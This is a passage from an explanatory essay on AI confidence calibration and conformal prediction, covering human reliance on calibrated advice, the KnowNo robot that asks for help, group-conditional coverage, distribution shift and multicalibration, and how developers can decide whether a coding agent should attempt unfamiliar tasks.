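A confidence gap of 10 points in either direction removed about 40% of the advice's benefit, and most people didn't notice the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the system was overconfident or underconfident and showed them which of its answers were right. About three quarters now recognized the problem. But they trusted the system's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their final accuracy didn't significantly improve.

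A more recent experiment varied confidence between high, medium and low from one piece of advice to the next. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and simulated AI advice that was right on ten of them. They classed eight pieces of advice as calibrated (right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence) and seven as miscalibrated (wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence). The other five had medium confidence.

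Fregosi and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose by 20 points after calibrated advice and by 2 points after miscalibrated advice. They also measured appropriate reliance, roughly the share of cases in which people followed right advice or resisted wrong advice. It was 0.47 for calibrated advice and 0.25 for miscalibrated advice.

Calibration in the usual sense can't be judged from one answer. A system that is right on 80% of its high-confidence answers may be perfectly calibrated, yet this study would class the other 20% as miscalibrated. The result is better evidence for the value of discrimination than of calibration, since people did well when confidence was higher for right advice than for wrong advice, and badly when it was higher for wrong advice.

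If the coding agent gave a confidence of 0.8, its users would probably check or reject too much of its familiar work and accept too much of its novel work.

### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a planning system for robots.

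Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here," and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability is above a cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

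The cutoff comes from past scenarios in which the right option is known.

1. For each of N past scenarios, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right option from 1.
2. Sort the results from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, find the one in position 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 past scenarios, q is the 90th smallest result. If q is 0.85, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives at least 0.15.

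The guarantee holds if the new scenario comes from the same source as the past ones, because its result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right option is in the set. With poor confidence scores the guarantee still holds, but the sets are larger, so the robot asks for help more often.

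Ren and colleagues used 400 past scenarios and a slightly stricter cutoff, so the guarantee holds for about 99% of the sets of scenarios they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task. Their method, KnowNo, reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly and that new scenarios come from the same source as the old ones.

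*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies related methods to language models that either give one answer or abstain. These methods limit the error rate among the answers a model gives.

### Average coverage and coverage for each case

A 90% guarantee can conceal the same differences as a global calibration score. If four fifths of a robot's scenarios are familiar and one fifth are novel, coverage could be 98% on the familiar ones and 58% on the novel ones, since

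0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a predicted range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

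One remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, is to calculate a separate cutoff for each group. If the robot's developer has enough past scenarios of both kinds, each kind gets its own 90% guarantee. But the groups can't overlap, and the developer has to choose them in advance.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual case, but earlier work had proved this impossible without assumptions, except in a useless form. Many cases never recur exactly, so however much data an evaluator has, the outcome in a particular case could differ greatly from what the data suggest. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for that case would have to allow for any outcome. For numerical predictions such as blood pressure, its ranges would have infinite average length.

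Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as 95% coverage in every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group that contains a tenth of the patients, coverage in that group is still 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, so protecting every possible group requires very wide ranges for everyone.

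A limited collection of groups is more manageable. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the single cutoff with one that varies with the features of the case, and their groups may overlap. With n past cases and a target of 90%, coverage in each group is between 0.90 and

0.90 + number of groups ÷ ((n + 1) × group's share of cases).

With 1,000 past cases and five groups, a group with a fifth of the cases has coverage between 90% and 92.5%. For a group with 1% of the cases, the formula's upper limit is above 100%, so it has no effect. Coverage for that group is still guaranteed to be at least 90%, but the robot might achieve this by keeping every option and asking for help every time. A randomized version of the method achieves exactly 90% in every group.

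The same method can protect against a chosen collection of changes in the mix of cases. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the user must know quite precisely what kinds of change to expect. In its experiments, the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary, partly because of the stronger guarantee.

### When the mix of tasks changes

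If novel scenarios rise from a fifth to half of the robot's work, its coverage falls from 90% to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 78%. The developer can restore average coverage to 90% by reweighting past scenarios when choosing the cutoff. Each novel scenario gets a weight of 2.5 because novel scenarios are now 2.5 times as common, and each familiar one gets 0.625 because familiar scenarios are 0.625 times as common.

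Estimating the weights requires descriptions of the new scenarios but not their outcomes. The weights must be accurate, though, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that earlier methods assumed either that the true weights were known or that the estimates had certain properties. Each new mix of scenarios also needs its own weights.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that one multicalibrated predictor can replace many separate reweightings. Let w(x) be the number of times more common a case x is in the new mix than in the old one. If the chance of success for each kind of case stays the same, then

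average of (outcome − confidence) in new mix = average of w(x) × (outcome − confidence) in old mix.

Multicalibration keeps the right side close to zero for every weighting in a chosen collection, so the left side is also close to zero, even though nobody has seen the new mix. For example, if the coding agent gave 0.9 to familiar tasks and 0.5 to novel ones, its mean confidence would match its success rate at any ratio of the two.

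Kim and colleagues tested this by predicting 15-year death rates in one US health survey from data in another. The rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second.

| Method | Error, all adults (points) | Error, ages 18 to 24 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first survey's average | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Reweight the first survey | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary predictor (random forest) | 1.1 | 6.0 |
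| Same predictor after multicalibration | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The ordinary predictor looked good overall but overestimated the death rate of young adults, which was 2.2%, by 6 percentage points. Multicalibration removed most of that error, although simple reweighting did better for this age group.

A second test, on voting, showed how much the choice of groups matters. Kim and colleagues exaggerated the differences between two sets of interviews. Multicalibration based on decision trees handled changes that followed a decision tree, but made large errors when they followed a smooth formula. As *HappyMap* (2023) explains, a good estimate is guaranteed only if the collection contains the weighting that describes the actual change.

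Kim and colleagues' result is about averages, so a predictor could have the right mean confidence in the new mix and still be miscalibrated at individual scores. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to the new mix, at least approximately.

These results, like any that rely on reweighting, assume that each kind of case succeeds as often as before and that the past data include every kind. If no past task involved a particular database, its weight can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by its share of past tasks, which is zero.

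### Two worlds with the same past

In two possible worlds, the coding agent has the same outcomes on the same 1,000 tasks, none of which involved a certain new database. It will succeed at 90% of tasks with that database in one world and 10% in the other.

Any method that uses only the record must give the same confidence c in both worlds. Its errors are |0.9 − c| and |0.1 − c|, which add up to at least 0.8, so the confidence is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the worlds. Choosing 0.5 limits the worst error to 0.4 but makes the agent miscalibrated in both worlds.

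Checking the confidence has the same limit. If an evaluator's test accepts a score of 0.9 with 95% probability in the first world, it also accepts it with 95% probability in the second, where the agent is overconfident by 0.8. A longer record wouldn't help if it still left out the database, and neither would descriptions of the new tasks, which are the same in both worlds. The evaluator can distinguish the worlds only by using outcomes from tasks with the new database.

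Real databases have a lot in common, so an agent that has mastered nine of them is unlikely to fail at 90% of its tasks with a tenth. A guarantee based on this reasoning is only as reliable as the belief that the databases resemble one another, though that belief may be well founded.

A region can also be missing from the record by chance. If one task in 1,000 involves the database, a random sample of 1,000 past tasks has a 37% chance of containing none.

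Certification can be impossible even when the old data overlap with the new. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider a system that must answer a minimum share of new questions while keeping its error rate on those answers below a limit. They assume that the mix of questions can change, but that each question stays as hard as before and no kind of question becomes more common by more than a fixed factor. They prove that if nothing else is known about the new mix, no procedure can reliably certify that the system meets both requirements for every such change, however much data the procedure uses.

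In their simulations of 1,024 settings, a procedure given the exact weights certified the system in 583, while one that had to estimate them certified it in only eight. Neither issued a false certificate. A simpler method without a formal guarantee significantly broke the requirements in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues applied their procedure to a real change, from SQuAD questions to questions about news articles, it did not certify the system.

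### What a developer can still do

Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. A developer might assume that the agent's success rate with a new database is within 20 percentage points of its rate with the most similar known one. If the known rate is 90%, the agent should succeed with the new database at least 70% of the time. That justifies attempting the task if a failure does twice as much harm as a success does good, because the cutoff is then 67%. If a failure does three times as much harm, the cutoff is 75%, so a 70% success rate would not justify an attempt.

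The developer can test the assumption on each known database by leaving out its results, predicting its success rate from the other databases, and comparing the prediction with the actual rate. If the assumption holds for nine databases out of ten, that is some evidence that it will hold for the next one, provided the next one is new in a similar way. Kamath and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they used one unfamiliar source to prepare for another.

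Novelty detection can identify a task unlike any in the record without using any outcomes. It doesn't show whether the agent will fail at that task, so Kamath and colleagues consider abstaining on everything unfamiliar too cautious.

The most direct remedy is to collect some outcomes early. Suppose the agent will face 250 tasks with the new database, and the developer thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −3, each attempt averages 0.6 in the first case and −1 in the second.

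- Declining all the tasks earns 0.
- Attempting them all earns 150 or loses 250, an average loss of 50.
- Attempting 20, and continuing only if at least 15 succeed, earns about 62 on average.

The trial of 20 tasks leads to the wrong decision 1% of the time if the true chance of success is 90%, and 2% of the time if it is 50%. An agent that declines every unfamiliar task never collects this evidence.

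A system can also use outcomes to adjust a conformal cutoff after every task. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes online methods that do this and work even under large and sudden changes. But they guarantee coverage only on average over the whole stream of tasks, so high coverage during months of routine work can offset low coverage during a migration.

When outcomes arrive too slowly for a trial, or a single failure would do too much damage, the developer can reduce the harm from failure instead of estimating its probability. If the agent works on a copy of the database and a person checks the result before release, the loss from a failure might be 0.5 instead of 3. As long as the check takes little effort, the cutoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.33, and the task is worth attempting even if the agent's true chance of success is only 50%.
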